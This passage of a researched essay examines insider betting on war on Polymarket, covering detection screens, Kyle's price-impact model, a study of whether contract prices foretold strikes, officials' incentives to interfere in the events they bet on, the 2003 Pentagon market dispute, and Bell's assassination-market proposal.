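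Gomez-Cram and his colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts, about 1 in 880 of their sample. The share of those accounts that belong to insiders depends on how common insiders are. Suppose the rule used to flag accounts catches 90% of insiders. If 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, the sample contains 1,720 insiders and the rule would have caught about 1,550 of them, nearly 80% of the list. If only 1 account in 10,000 does, the rule would have caught about 155, or 8% of the list. The list would look the same in both cases, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

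A second screen helps if it uses different information. In the example above, another screen of the same quality would raise the share of insiders among the accounts flagged from 8% to about 89% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The published screens probably share many of their mistakes, because nearly all of them count winning or making a profit as a sign of an insider, and lucky bettors do both. Bank records or evidence of a job in a military planning unit would add much more. Nechepurenko suggests using one screen to pick out accounts, then the leakage score to pick out the markets in which they traded, and then having a person review what is left.

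A flag is therefore a good reason to preserve records, ask a platform or exchange who owns an account, and look at other accounts with the same source of money, but not to name someone as a criminal or conclude that a government has leaked its plans. Outside researchers usually cannot go much further. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the money often leads to a company that holds funds for thousands of customers, and only investigators with subpoena power can find out which customer it was. Mitts thinks that most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect, and describes Van Dyke as an exception because he was easy to trace.

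### Looking for insiders before the event

The screens described above rely on information that is available only after the event. While a contract is still trading, nobody outside the operation knows whether a bet will win, whether the account will later go quiet, or whether the bet came an hour or a month before the strike. Public information also looks different before an attack than it does afterwards. After an attack, the purchase made 71 minutes earlier is easy to pick out, but on most days no attack follows similar purchases.

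Nechepurenko designed ForesightFlow to use only what an observer could see at the time. It would check whether buyers greatly outnumber sellers, how far each dollar moves the price, whether the price keeps drifting in one direction, and whether trades come in bursts. It would also give each wallet a novelty score, which would be higher if the wallet is less than 48 hours old, has traded in fewer than three markets or gets its money from few sources. A machine-learning model would then combine these signals into a probability that insiders are moving the price.

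One part of the novelty score does not work for predicting strikes. A wallet scores higher if it trades within two hours of settlement, but a contract on a strike can settle as soon as the strike happens. To apply this measure beforehand, an observer would already have to know when the strike would happen.

The model also needs examples to learn from, but Nechepurenko estimates that the public record contains only 10 to 30 clear cases. He planned to label more using his leakage score, which can rate only a few markets reliably. In a pilot study of 725 markets, he replaced the real time of the news with a fixed time before settlement, and the scores did not distinguish these markets from a comparison group. By May 2026 he had published the design but had not yet trained and tested the full detector.

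False alarms also add up when a detector runs all the time. One that checks 100 contracts every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks would produce about 24 false alarms a day, while real leaks before military operations would be much rarer.

Some traders seem to follow suspected insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that around major military events, the Orcas bet first, then large traders and automated accounts followed and made most of the total profit. The researchers see this as a sign that the followers were watching the blockchain, although some may have reacted to the same news or to the rising price.

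A trader can profit from a signal far too weak to prove insider trading in court. Suppose a contract costs 7.5 cents, only 8% of the accounts flagged for buying it are insiders who always win, and the rest win 7.5% of the time. Copying a flagged account would then win about 15% of the time, twice what the price implies. In practice, the copier often pays more, because the insider and other copiers have already bought the cheapest shares. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying in October 2026 by following wallets that seemed skilled, though not specifically insiders. Simulated trades made about $44, while real ones lost about $3. The real trading began six days later, so the two results are not strictly comparable, and a test of less than two weeks with such small sums cannot show whether copying works in the long run.

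## What prices gave away before strikes happened

If insiders' trades push up the price of a contract on a strike, a government that fears an attack could learn from the price alone that one is coming, without identifying the insiders. So far, prices would have given it little help with the date. They often showed that a conflict was likely to turn violent, but a day before the public learned of a strike, the most heavily traded contract on it typically cost only 32 cents. In the best-known cases, much of the suspicious money was bet in the last few hours.

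### How a secret gets into a price

Suppose an officer who knows that a strike will take place tonight starts buying shares at 7 cents. His order uses up the cheapest shares on offer, so the next ones cost more. Sellers may also raise their prices in case he knows something, but they cannot be sure, because gamblers and people hedging against a war buy the same shares. How far the price rises depends on the market's depth, the number of shares a trader can buy before the price moves by a given amount.

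Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, set out the standard model of this process. One insider knows what an asset will be worth. Other traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see the total of all orders, but not who placed them, and set the price at the value they expect the asset to have. In a single round of trading:

price = starting price + λ × (insider's order + random orders)

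Here λ (lambda) is the amount by which each extra share raises the price. The insider knows that a bigger order makes all his shares more expensive. If the asset is really worth *v*, his expected profit from buying *x* shares is:

(*v* − starting price − λ*x*) × *x*

This profit is largest when *x* = (*v* − starting price) ÷ 2λ. An order of that size moves the price by half the gap between the starting price and the true value. If the price is 40 cents and the insider knows the asset is worth 60, he buys enough to bring the price to 50 on average. After the round, the market makers' uncertainty about the value, measured as a variance, falls by half.

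The market makers choose λ by comparing how much the insider might know with how much random trading there is:

λ = *s* ÷ 2*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the asset's value and *n* that of the random orders. If *s* is 20 cents and *n* is 100,000 shares, an order for 10,000 shares raises the price by one cent. If random trading doubles, the same order raises the price by only half a cent. The insider then doubles his order, the price moves as far as before, and he makes twice the profit. In this model, a busier market on war does not hide a secret any better, but it pays more for one.

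When there are many rounds, the insider spreads out his purchases, and the price reaches the true value just as trading ends.

### Why a strike contract can give away less

Under Kyle's halfway rule, an insider's buying should raise the price of a contract from 7.5 cents to about 54 cents if the contract is about to pay a dollar. Van Dyke allegedly bought 436,000 shares before the raid on Caracas, but the price stayed below 13 cents apart from one brief jump.

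Part of the explanation is that Van Dyke had moved about $35,000 into his trading account, whereas Kyle's insider can buy as much as he likes and does not mind risk. A strike contract is also worth either a dollar or nothing, while Kyle assumes a value that follows a bell curve. Sellers who ask 7 cents think a strike is very unlikely, and it takes strong evidence to change their minds. If they see a kind of order that is three times as common when a strike is coming as when it is not, the odds of a strike rise from 7:93 to 21:93, which gives a price of about 18 cents. The order would have to be about 13 times as common before a strike to raise the price to 50 cents.

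Kyle also assumes that everyone knows when trading will end. *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon* (Çetin, 2016) studies a yes-or-no asset whose outcome becomes public at an unpredictable time, building on *Information in Securities Markets* (Back and Baruch, 2004). The insider knows the outcome but not when it will be announced. Her buying pushes the price towards the truth, but the announcement always comes before the price gets there, so the price jumps at that point.

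An officer who knows the date of a strike is much like the insider in Kyle's model and can keep buying until the last evening. An official who knows only that the president has decided to attack is more like the insider in Çetin's model, and the strike may come while the contract's price is still low. Neither model fits completely, because a strike settles the contract as Yes immediately, while it can settle as No only at the deadline. Each day without a strike is therefore evidence for No and lowers the price, even while an insider is buying.

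Trading data from Polymarket also suggest that a single insider would struggle to move a busy market. *Polymarket-v1 Database* estimates that in 6,223 yes-or-no markets, a typical unexpected order moved the price permanently by about 0.15 cents, and by a similar amount that soon faded. At that rate, lifting a contract from 7 cents to 50 would take nearly 300 such orders, all in the same direction.

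Unlike Kyle's market makers, however, anyone watching Polymarket can see individual trades and the wallets behind them. Even so, the trades are hard to interpret quickly. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) compared 52 days of Polymarket's live public feed with the blockchain record. An observer using only the feed would correctly tell a purchase from a sale about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. To know that somebody was buying, the observer has to match the trade with its entry on the blockchain.

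### How often the price was right a day before

*Whether Is Not When*, an October 2026 study by Fan and colleagues, is the broadest test of whether prices gave warning. They started with 3,686 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that paid out on Yes and could be settled by a single news report. They counted the 28 February attack on Iran, which settled many contracts at once, as one event. They then kept only events that began something or marked a turning point, and dropped those that were scheduled in advance or depended on elections, domestic politics or official statements. This left 256 events.

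To measure how early a price moved, the researchers also had to know when each event became public. Settlement times are a poor guide because settlement can take days. Instead, an AI agent searched the web for the earliest report that met the contract's rules, including posts by officials and broadcasts in local languages. It ran the search twice for each event, and the two answers were within five minutes for about half of the events. When they differed, a third search used both answers to look for the right one. The researchers also checked the times of the first 200 events by hand. They dropped 47 events whose times still disagreed by more than six hours or failed another check, and one whose contract was about something *not* happening.

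The 208 remaining events are a reasonably solid sample. Fan and colleagues used the events' dates to work out which deadlines had been met, and their results matched Polymarket's settlements for 98% of the contracts. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates traders know long in advance.

For each event, the study tracked the most heavily traded contract among those that eventually paid out, and counted its price as correct if it was at least 50 cents. One day before the first report, 193 of the 208 geopolitical events had a contract trading, and the price was correct for 109, or 56%. It was correct for all 51 rate decisions. A week before, the figures were 43% for geopolitical events and 98% for rate decisions, and only 132 of the geopolitical events had a contract. Polymarket opened the other 76 contracts less than a week before the event, so their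 prices could not have given an earlier warning.

The average hides a large difference between kinds of event:

| Event | Number of events | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97 cents |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76 cents |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32 cents |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32 cents |

Officials often announce or hint at a meeting before it takes place, but they have good reason to conceal a strike. Fan and colleagues found that contracts on talks cost 37 cents more than contracts on strikes, even after allowing for how near the deadline was, how much the contract was traded and how old it was. They also found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warning, which fits Kyle's result that extra random trading does not make prices more informative.

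The 56% probably overstates how much warning prices gave. Fan and colleagues chose each contract from those that had paid out, and an observer the day before could not have known which ones would. Contracts with high prices also often had distant deadlines. Among the 312 contracts on these events that were trading a day before, the median price was 10 cents if the deadline fell within a day after the event and 78 cents if it fell 90 days or more after. A price of 78 cents on a contract with three months left gives little reason to expect a strike within a day.

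The price was correct for 64% of events six hours before the first report and for 78% one minute before. Leaks may explain some of this rise, but some of it probably reflects earlier reports that the searches missed. Residents can post videos of explosions long before a government confirms an attack, and traders may see the posts. For 157 of 353 contracts, the price had risen to at least 95 cents and stayed high before the first report that the searches found, typically three hours before. Two searches dated the first report within six minutes of each other for 126 events. For these, the share of correct prices rose by only 8 percentage points between six hours and one minute before the report, from 67% to 75%, compared with 14 points for all events.

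### Whether an attack would come, and when

The price of a contract on a strike combines two forecasts, one of whether there will be a strike at all and one of when it will come. Fan and colleagues separated them by using all the deadlines in a ladder together:

*F*(*d*) = *π* × *G*(*d*)

*F*(*d*), the price of the contract with deadline *d*, is the implied probability of a strike by that date. *π*, the price of the contract with the last deadline, is the implied probability that a strike happens at all. *G*(*d*) = *F*(*d*)/*π* is the implied probability that a strike happens by *d* if it happens at all. On 21 February 2026, a week before the attack on Iran, the December contract cost 75 cents and the February one 20 cents, so *π* was 0.75 and *G* for 28 February was about 0.27.

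To measure how good such a forecast was, they used the log score, which is the logarithm to base 2 of the probability that the forecast gave to what really happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gave the true outcome a probability of one half scores −1. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits into two parts. If the Iran ladder had only the contracts for 28 February, 31 March and 31 December, the score for 21 February would be:

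log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27
−2.32 = −0.42 − 1.91 (rounded)

Most of the error was in the date. If the event never happens, there is no date to predict, so the score is just log₂(1 − *π*).

A score means little without something to compare it with. For whether the event would happen, the comparison was the share of similar ladders on which it did. For the date, Fan and colleagues kept the market's *π* but assumed that the event was equally likely to happen on any remaining day, provided that it had not happened yet. On 21 February, 313 days remained until the last deadline, so this comparison forecast gave a strike within seven days a probability of:

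1 − (1 − 0.75)^(7 ÷ 313) ≈ 0.03

The market's 20% was more than six times as high. Traders sensed that an attack might be close, presumably from the forces gathering around Iran.

On most days and for most conflicts, prices revealed much less. Fan and colleagues scored 282 ladders once a day, for a total of 12,573 daily forecasts. On average, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and only 0.04 bits about when. A gain of 0.25 bits means the probability that prices implied for the true outcome was about 19% higher than the comparison forecast's, on a geometric average, and 0.04 bits means about 3% higher. The date therefore accounted for roughly one eighth of the information in prices. The uncertainty range for the gain on the date includes zero, so that gain might be due to chance.

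Almost all the information that prices gave about dates came from days when traders already thought the event at least as likely as not (*π* ≥ 0.5). When *π* was below 0.2, prices predicted the date less accurately than the comparison forecast did. Prices are therefore least useful to a government worried about a surprise attack in a conflict that looks quiet.

Fan and colleagues also estimated the date of each event directly from the ladder, using the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. One day before the event, this method gave a date for 42 of the 50 events with a suitable ladder. The date was typically 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the event in only 11 cases.

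Profits can be split the same way. Of the $800 profit on 1,000 February shares bought on 21 February, about $67 came from being right that there would be a strike before the end of the year, and about $733 from being right about the date. Although prices revealed little about dates, gains and losses from betting on them added up to $836 million across all the ladders, compared with $662 million from betting on whether the events would happen.

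The design of the contracts encourages such bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Yes shares in single-day contracts cost 10 cents on average, compared with 43 cents for contracts that covered more than a week. At these prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 on a single-day contract and $1,325 on a longer one. Because single-day contracts are priced so low, they pay the most to an insider who knows the date and are also the least likely to look alarming after the insider has bought them.

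### Six weeks of prices on Iran

The contracts on a US strike on Iran show what an observer would have seen day by day. The prices in this table come from the trading data of Fan and colleagues:

| Date in 2026 | Contract | Price of Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Strike by 31 January | 78 cents | No |
| 30 January | Strike by 28 February | about 60 cents | Yes |
| 21 February | Strike by 28 February | 20 cents | Yes |
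| 27 February | Strike by 28 February | 7 cents | Yes |

Sudden bets on a US strike on Iran in mid-January looked like an urgent warning, but no strike came that month. IBTimes UK's *Suspicious Polymarket Bet Sparks Fears of US Strike on Iran* compared them with the bets placed before the capture of Maduro less than two weeks earlier and suggested that somebody was betting on secrets. A government that had put its forces on alert because of the price would have done so more than six weeks early.

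As the attack approached, prices gave the same observer less reason to expect it. On 23 February, bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported a 2% chance of a strike that day, 6% by the 25th and 13% by the 27th. People had by then traded $372 million on this set of contracts with different deadlines, so thin trading doesn't explain the low odds. A week before the attack, 8 of the 18 contracts that the attack later settled as Yes cost more than 50 cents. The day before the attack, only 3 of 19 did, and all three had deadlines at least a month away.

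Much of the fall in the February contract's price came from the passage of time. If traders had thought the daily risk was the same on 27 February as on 21 February, the price would have dropped from 20 cents to between 3 and 6 cents, depending on the hour. It was actually 7 cents, so a day before the largest American attack on Iran, traders considered the next day or two only slightly more dangerous than the average day of the previous week.

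False alarms like January's happened on other ladders too. Among 180 contracts that expired without a payout in the 90 days before an event, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day, but all 35 were below 50 cents one day before their deadlines. Prices for near dates therefore fell fairly reliably when nothing was about to happen, but they also fell before real strikes.

### Whether the wallets gave away more than the price

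An observer could also watch the buyers instead of the price. Fan and colleagues tested this by sorting accounts into new accounts, those that seemed skilled at betting on dates, the largest 1% by volume, and everybody else. They tried to predict whether an event would happen within three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus each group's net purchases of the contract with the nearest deadline over the previous 24 hours.

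The predictions were scored by the chance that a day shortly before an event got a higher risk estimate than a day with no event to follow. Prices alone scored 93.5%. Adding the purchases lowered the score to 92.3%, probably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for other conflicts. New accounts and large accounts did buy slightly more before events, but adding their purchases never raised the score by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

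Some accounts nevertheless seem to be good at betting on dates. Fan and colleagues estimate that 7% to 11% of the accounts that had traded on at least ten ladders have real skill. Those that did well on the earlier ladders were more than twice as likely as other accounts to do well on the later ones. The top 1% of winners took 80% of the profits from betting on dates. These regular winners could be people who follow the news closely and know how fast military plans tend to move. Most are not newcomers who learned one secret.

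This result is compatible with the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's finding that suspected insiders were the first to bet before major military events, because the two findings cover different periods and events. The Collective examined selected military events after they had happened. Fan and colleagues asked whether purchases would have helped on all days and in all conflicts, including the many days when new accounts bought shares and nothing followed.

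Fan and colleagues also read the ladders only once a day, at midnight UTC, and some of the most suspicious bets came after the last reading before an attack. Van Dyke allegedly bought more than half of his shares between 8:30 and 10 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January, which was between 1:30 and 3 a.m. UTC on 3 January. The raid was over before the next reading. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that between 5 and 6 a.m. UTC on 28 February, large sums went into bets on imminent attacks on Iran, where the strikes began at 6:15.

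The study therefore gives good evidence that wallets do not reveal strikes days in advance, but it provides little evidence about the last few hours, when observers may have been able to see signs of a strike. The price of the February contract rose from 7 cents the day before the news broke to 17 cents 71 minutes before it, and six new accounts were buying. Whale Alert's *Polymarket attracts record 'World' volumes as U.S.-Iran bets top $529 million* (2026) reports that one of them bought about 560,000 shares. To make $1.2 million, the six together would have needed to buy roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million shares at 10 to 20 cents each.

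These purchases were large for new accounts, but small beside the nearly $90 million traded on the February contract over its lifetime. An observer would also have had to work out what they meant within an hour, at the weekend, after the January bets had been a false alarm. An hour is enough time for an air force to move aircraft or get commanders out of a known building, but not to check whether a rumour from a betting site is true.

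Wallet activity gave a longer warning before the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, an account called "Skoobidoobnj" began betting on the attack about ten hours beforehand. It started with about $1,000, bet again an hour later, and staked nearly $9,000 in all. Ten hours is enough to prepare for an attack, but anyone watching would have had to act on a few thousand dollars in bets from a stranger.

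A small bet by a suspected insider can become more noticeable when other traders copy it. The 152 suspicious wallets in military markets staked only about $2 million on longshots, according to Task & Purpose, a news site that covers the US military. That is about a thousandth of the $1.9 billion in trading that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted in such markets up to March 2026. But *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when one of these wallets bet on an American attack on Iran hours before the bombing began, two other traders followed with $200,000 and $100,000. Some traders use AI programs that search for likely insiders and send alerts.

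Nechepurenko could calculate a leakage score for only one contract on the Iran conflict, and it adds little on this point. In *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, he started with 18 contracts and had to discard 17, mainly because the event came before the market opened or he had no price data. The remaining contract was on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. Its price had been falling over the previous day and did not move in the two hours before the event, which he takes as evidence against a last-minute rush by insiders. But he times the event at midnight at the start of 3 April, which looks like a date recorded without an hour. If the rescue mission took place later that day, he examined the wrong two hours.

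### Strategic and tactical secrets

These cases involve a strategic secret, which is whether a government intends to attack, and a tactical secret, which is when, where and how it will do so. Before the attack of June 2025, the United States and Israel kept both. Walberg (2026) points out in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market* that by February 2026 only the tactical secret was left. Analysts outside government had been following satellite images, aircraft carrier movements and officials' cryptic statements, and many people stayed up waiting for the war to begin.

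Iran's government could infer from a 75-cent contract running until December that most traders expected an attack by then. It could already see the American ships, so this can hardly have been news. It didn't know the date of the attack, and the market predicted that little better than a forecast that treated every day as equally likely.

A market could reveal more if the planned attack were still secret. If nobody expected an attack and a contract rose from 2 cents to 15 because people who knew of the plan were buying, the target could learn something new from the price. The evidence so far does not show that prices reliably give this kind of warning. The dates implied by prices were particularly inaccurate on ladders where traders thought the event unlikely. Contracts on secret plans also attract few traders before the crisis becomes public, and for more than a third of the events that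 Fan and colleagues studied, the most heavily traded contract did not exist a week before.

Other markets have also had difficulty predicting war. Fan and colleagues cite 2017 research by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, who found from government bond prices that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war and were surprised when it began. They also cite an older argument by Erik Gartzke that war is hard to predict because governments hide what they know and have reasons to bluff. An attacker could also reschedule a strike after seeing that market prices had revealed its timing, so the strikes that go ahead as planned may disproportionately be those that the market failed to predict.

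### Whether any target acted on the odds

No published case shows that a government moved its forces, hid its leaders or changed its plans because of a price on Polymarket. The claim that governments watch these markets is an inference. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that if speculators can spot suspicious bets and copy them in time to profit, armies and intelligence agencies can do the same. That is plausible, since the data are free and an intelligence agency has more staff and better software than a gambler. Landymore quotes the view that it would be "naive" to think foreign agencies are not monitoring the markets, but neither source names an agency that has done so.

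American forces found Maduro in Caracas on 3 January, and the strikes on Iran killed Khamenei, which suggests that the two men got no usable warning or did not trust it. But both had many other reasons to expect an attack and may have thought they were safe where they were, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone in their governments was watching the betting odds.

The lack of a known case of a government reacting to betting prices is only weak evidence that the danger is small. A government that learned of an attack from a betting site would have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity might lead the platform to close the market or the insiders to stop trading. The attacker might see a convoy leave its base an hour early and not know why. Evidence of such a reaction would probably come from intercepted messages or captured records, which armed forces rarely publish.

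## Whether officials and soldiers gain a reason to change events

Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke of profiting from the raid on Caracas, not of changing it. But anyone who has bet heavily on a military operation has a reason to care whether and when it happens, and some of the people who could place such bets also make those decisions. An official or soldier with an account on a platform may be tempted to trade on a secret, sell information to another bettor, or withhold information he ought to report. He may also be tempted to change the thing he has bet on, by influencing the event, its date or the evidence that settles the contract.

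Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, distinguish between knowing an outcome and controlling it. An employee who sees a company's finished ranking before its release can win a bet on it but cannot alter it. A political candidate who bets on her own plans has stolen no information, but she can decide who gets paid. The two law professors call a contract "corruption-prone" if a trader can influence its outcome, personally or through people under the trader's influence. Many war contracts fit that definition because a handful of people decide whether and when to strike.

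People do give in to this temptation when the act is easy. In July 2026 the CFTC found that the former congressman George Santos had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, and had posted misleading statements about his plans in order to move the price. He had to give up $17,570 and pay a penalty of about the same size. US prosecutors have also charged two professional baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for bettors. Ordering a missile strike is a much graver act than throwing a bad pitch and involves far more people.

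### Selling a warning or sitting on it

An intelligence analyst who spots signs of an attack could delay telling his superiors so that he has more time to buy shares cheaply. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's cancelled market, discussed this problem among company employees in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). He suggested that a team should trade on its findings before its members are allowed to trade individually. That could work where an employer runs the market and sees every account, but an army cannot impose it on anonymous wallets at an offshore platform.

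Selling secret information requires a partner, which adds risk but lets the seller stay off the trading record. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian over bets that allegedly relied on classified plans. The charges include bribery as well as security offences, so the case may involve the sale of information as well as betting on it.

A bet can also discourage someone from giving a warning that would delay an operation. If a soldier held 436,000 Yes shares in a contract with a deadline of 31 January and noticed a fault that might postpone the raid until February, reporting it could cost him $436,000. He might then convince himself that the fault was not serious.

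### A payoff test

How strongly a bet tempts someone to interfere depends on the size of the bet and on how much he can do. Suppose a person holds *N* Yes shares. The chance of a payout is *q* if he does nothing and *r* if he interferes. Each share pays a dollar, so interfering raises the average value of his shares by:

*N* × (*r* − *q*) dollars

Interfering is financially worthwhile for an official or soldier only if his gain from it exceeds the added risk of detection multiplied by what detection would cost him. The share price matters because it limits how many shares he can buy.

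The table applies this to three people who each hold about 436,000 shares that cost $32,538, as Van Dyke allegedly did. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Person | Chance of payout if he does nothing | Chance if he interferes | Average profit without interfering | Extra from interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior officer on the raid | 60% | 61% | $229,000 | $4,400 |
| Planner who sets the date | 30% | 90% | $98,000 | $262,000 |
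| Head of government | 5% | 95% | −$11,000 | $392,000 |

The junior officer makes almost all of his betting profit from the secret. If detection would cost him $2 million in lost liberty, pay and pension, raising the risk of detection by 0.2 percentage points would cancel the gain from interfering.

He could more easily make a raid fail than succeed, but betting on failure pays badly when the public thinks a raid unlikely. When a Yes share costs 7.5 cents, a No share costs 92.5 cents, so $32,538 spent on No shares would earn only about $2,600. The motive to interfere is stronger when traders expect an attack. A week before the strikes on Iran, a Yes share in the contract with a 31 March deadline cost 63 cents. The same sum spent on No shares then would have earned about $55,000 if someone had delayed the attack until April.

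The planner has a stronger motive, because deadlines make a small change of date valuable. He only has to recommend Saturday instead of Monday for an attack that his government has already decided on. On the same assumption of $2 million, he would gain from interfering unless it raised his risk of detection by more than 13%. The change would also be hard to spot. Macey and Enriques make this point about baseball, where a pitcher who deliberately throws a ball instead of a strike looks the same as one who misses the strike zone by accident. But a planner rarely has the final say, and colleagues who know the reasons for the original date may ask why he wants to change it.

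The head of government would lose the bet unless he ordered the attack, so his profit depends entirely on his power to order it. Yet $392,000 is a small reward for a leader who could lose office, start a war and disgrace himself. If he valued what he might lose at $50 million, an added 0.8% chance of losing it would be enough to deter him. A leader who expected to control any investigation would see less risk.

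He could not make the bet worthwhile just by buying more shares. Suppose every 100,000 shares he buys raise the price by one cent, which is roughly consistent with Van Dyke's alleged purchases. Starting at 7.5 cents, a buyer who was certain of the outcome would make about $3 million if he stopped when the price reached 50 cents, and about $4.3 million if he continued until it reached a dollar. The rising price would alert the target and attract other buyers long before it reached a dollar.

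Bettors on the other side have the opposite motive. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which every trader can make an effort to raise or lower the chance of an event. Those who have bet on Yes push it up, those who have bet on No push it down, and part of the effort cancels out. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose estimate is further from the price pushes harder. Suppose one thinks the chance is 20% and the other 3%. The price settles at about 8 cents, which is 12 points from the optimist's estimate and 5 from the pessimist's, so the optimist pushes harder. In this model, betting makes the event somewhat more likely whenever the price is below 50 cents. However, the model concerns projects such as the opening of a factory, and it assumes that both sides have equal power to influence the outcome. People who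 have bet against a strike will seldom have as much power to stop it as a president has to order it.

The payoff test also assumes that people weigh their gains rationally. *Terrorism futures* (2007), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raises the objection that even a small stake can affect the judgment of someone in power. An official who has bet $5,000 on a strike would be foolish to start a war for it, but he might find the arguments for attacking a little more convincing. The test cannot measure that effect, which would be difficult to prove in any single case.

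### The senators, the economist and the terrorists

The dispute over the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003 was mostly about terrorists rather than soldiers. Senators Wyden and Dorgan argued that terrorists could profit by betting on an attack they were planning, or place false bets to mislead intelligence agencies. Tom Daschle, then the Senate Democratic leader, said the market could give people an incentive to commit terrorism. The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a similar objection, which he called "moral hazard", meaning that a contract can make people behave worse because of what it pays.

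OODA Loop (2003) reported Hanson's first reply, that intelligence gathering already involves paying unsavoury people and that a market would avoid such compromises. This answers the complaint that the market was distasteful, but not the complaint about incentives, because a spy agency chooses whom it pays, while an open market pays anyone who holds the right shares.

In his 2006 chapter, he accepted that people could in principle profit from sabotage, noting that some have murdered for life insurance. But he knew of no one who had successfully used financial markets this way. Investigators looked for suspicious trades made before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found none. The closest case was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the firm's shares fell, then set off a destructive program in about 1,000 of its computers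 in 2002. The program caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall, and the authorities soon caught him.

Hanson argued that such cases are rare because saboteurs need secrecy. Prices move for many reasons, so a saboteur needs several attacks to be reasonably sure of a profit. A person able to carry out one attack usually cannot carry out a series, and a rich backer risks detection each time he tries to recruit another saboteur. Saboteurs could also win less money in event markets than in stock markets.

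A contract that pays a dollar if a particular attack happens removes part of this obstacle. Duronio lost because the share price did not react to the damage he caused. On Polymarket, the attack itself would settle the contract, so a single act could be enough to win the bet. Hanson wrote that sabotage would be a greater danger in markets on small events that one person could directly influence, and he defended the Policy Analysis Market mainly on the grounds that it would have dealt with broad political trends. Polymarket's contracts on attacks by a particular day are much closer to what the senators feared. Hanson did not rule out such contracts, and according to Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, he later argued that markets might have some value for predicting specific features of terrorist attacks.

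One objection in *Roll the bones* (2003), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, was that a terrorist could bet a small amount on one of hundreds of thousands of possible targets, each very unlikely to be hit, and win a great deal without the bet attracting attention. If the chance of an attack on one building were 1 in 10,000, a fair bet of $100 would pay $1 million. Somebody would have to be willing to risk that million to win $100, though, and the objector conceded that there might not be enough money on the other side of the bet.

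Hanson also proposed limits on bets. Suppose an employee would gain $200 worth of reputation if a project finished on time, and his company thinks a net gain of $100 is enough to keep him honest. It could then let him hold bets that pay up to $100 if the project is late. A military could similarly limit how much a soldier could win from a failed operation. But the company knows that it wants the project finished on time, whereas a government often doesn't know until the last moment whether it should attack. A stake in either outcome could distort that decision. The limits would also be hard to enforce on Polymarket, where one person can use several wallets.

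Hanson responded to the fear of false bets by arguing that someone who buys at the wrong price loses money to better-informed traders, which attracts more of them and tends to correct the price. In some experiments, attempts to distort prices had little lasting effect. He conceded an exception, important for markets on war, in which terrorists distort the price most before their largest attacks. A market could then become more accurate on average and still miss the attacks that did the most harm.

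His later post *Market Sabotage is Rare* adds a case from 2010, in which somebody who had bet against a European company's shares poisoned its chief executive. The victim survived and the authorities caught the poisoner. Hanson concluded that sabotage for profit succeeds mainly when one person can trade with his own money, cause the harm himself and feel safe from detection. A planner who sets the date of a strike comes close to meeting these conditions. Hanson's first remedy was to make sure investigators can subpoena trading records, which is much harder when an offshore platform does not know its customers' identities.

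A reader of the post objected that stock traders were the wrong comparison, and that the history of horse poisonings was a better guide to how gamblers behave than the history of attacks on chief executives. The objection is fair, because betting on the rigged baseball pitches is more like betting on a single military strike than trading shares in a large company is.

Hanson also tried to show that the public had misjudged the Pentagon's market. His study of 396 media articles, whose abstract appears in the blog post *terrorism futures*, compared the impression each article gave of the market with signs of how well informed the article was, such as its length and whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. He found that better-informed articles were more favourable. The senators may therefore have described the project unfairly, but the study cannot show whether a market on attacks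 would reward attackers.

### Bell's assassination market

A few years before the Pentagon's project, Jim Bell proposed a market that was meant to cause deaths. The idea grew out of discussions among the cypherpunks, a group that hoped encryption would weaken governments. According to the magazine Reason, the cypherpunk Tim May had listed such markets among the things that truly anonymous digital cash would make possible. Bell's essay "Assassination Politics" described a scheme in which people would contribute anonymously to a prize linked to a named person. An organisation would pay the prize to whoever had correctly predicted the date of that person's death, which the killer would be best able to do.

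Bell thought that the threat of assassination would restrain politicians and officials. In an exchange that Bell (1996) quotes, Bill Frantz objected that the system would be most useful to an angry group that wanted to silence one person, such as a campaigner against school prayer. Bell disputed this but admitted that he could not rule out abuse, just as a gun seller cannot guarantee how a buyer will use the gun. He complained that his opponents did not back their objections with numbers, but he had no reliable numbers either. A system that lets anonymous donors order a killing has no way to protect an innocent target.

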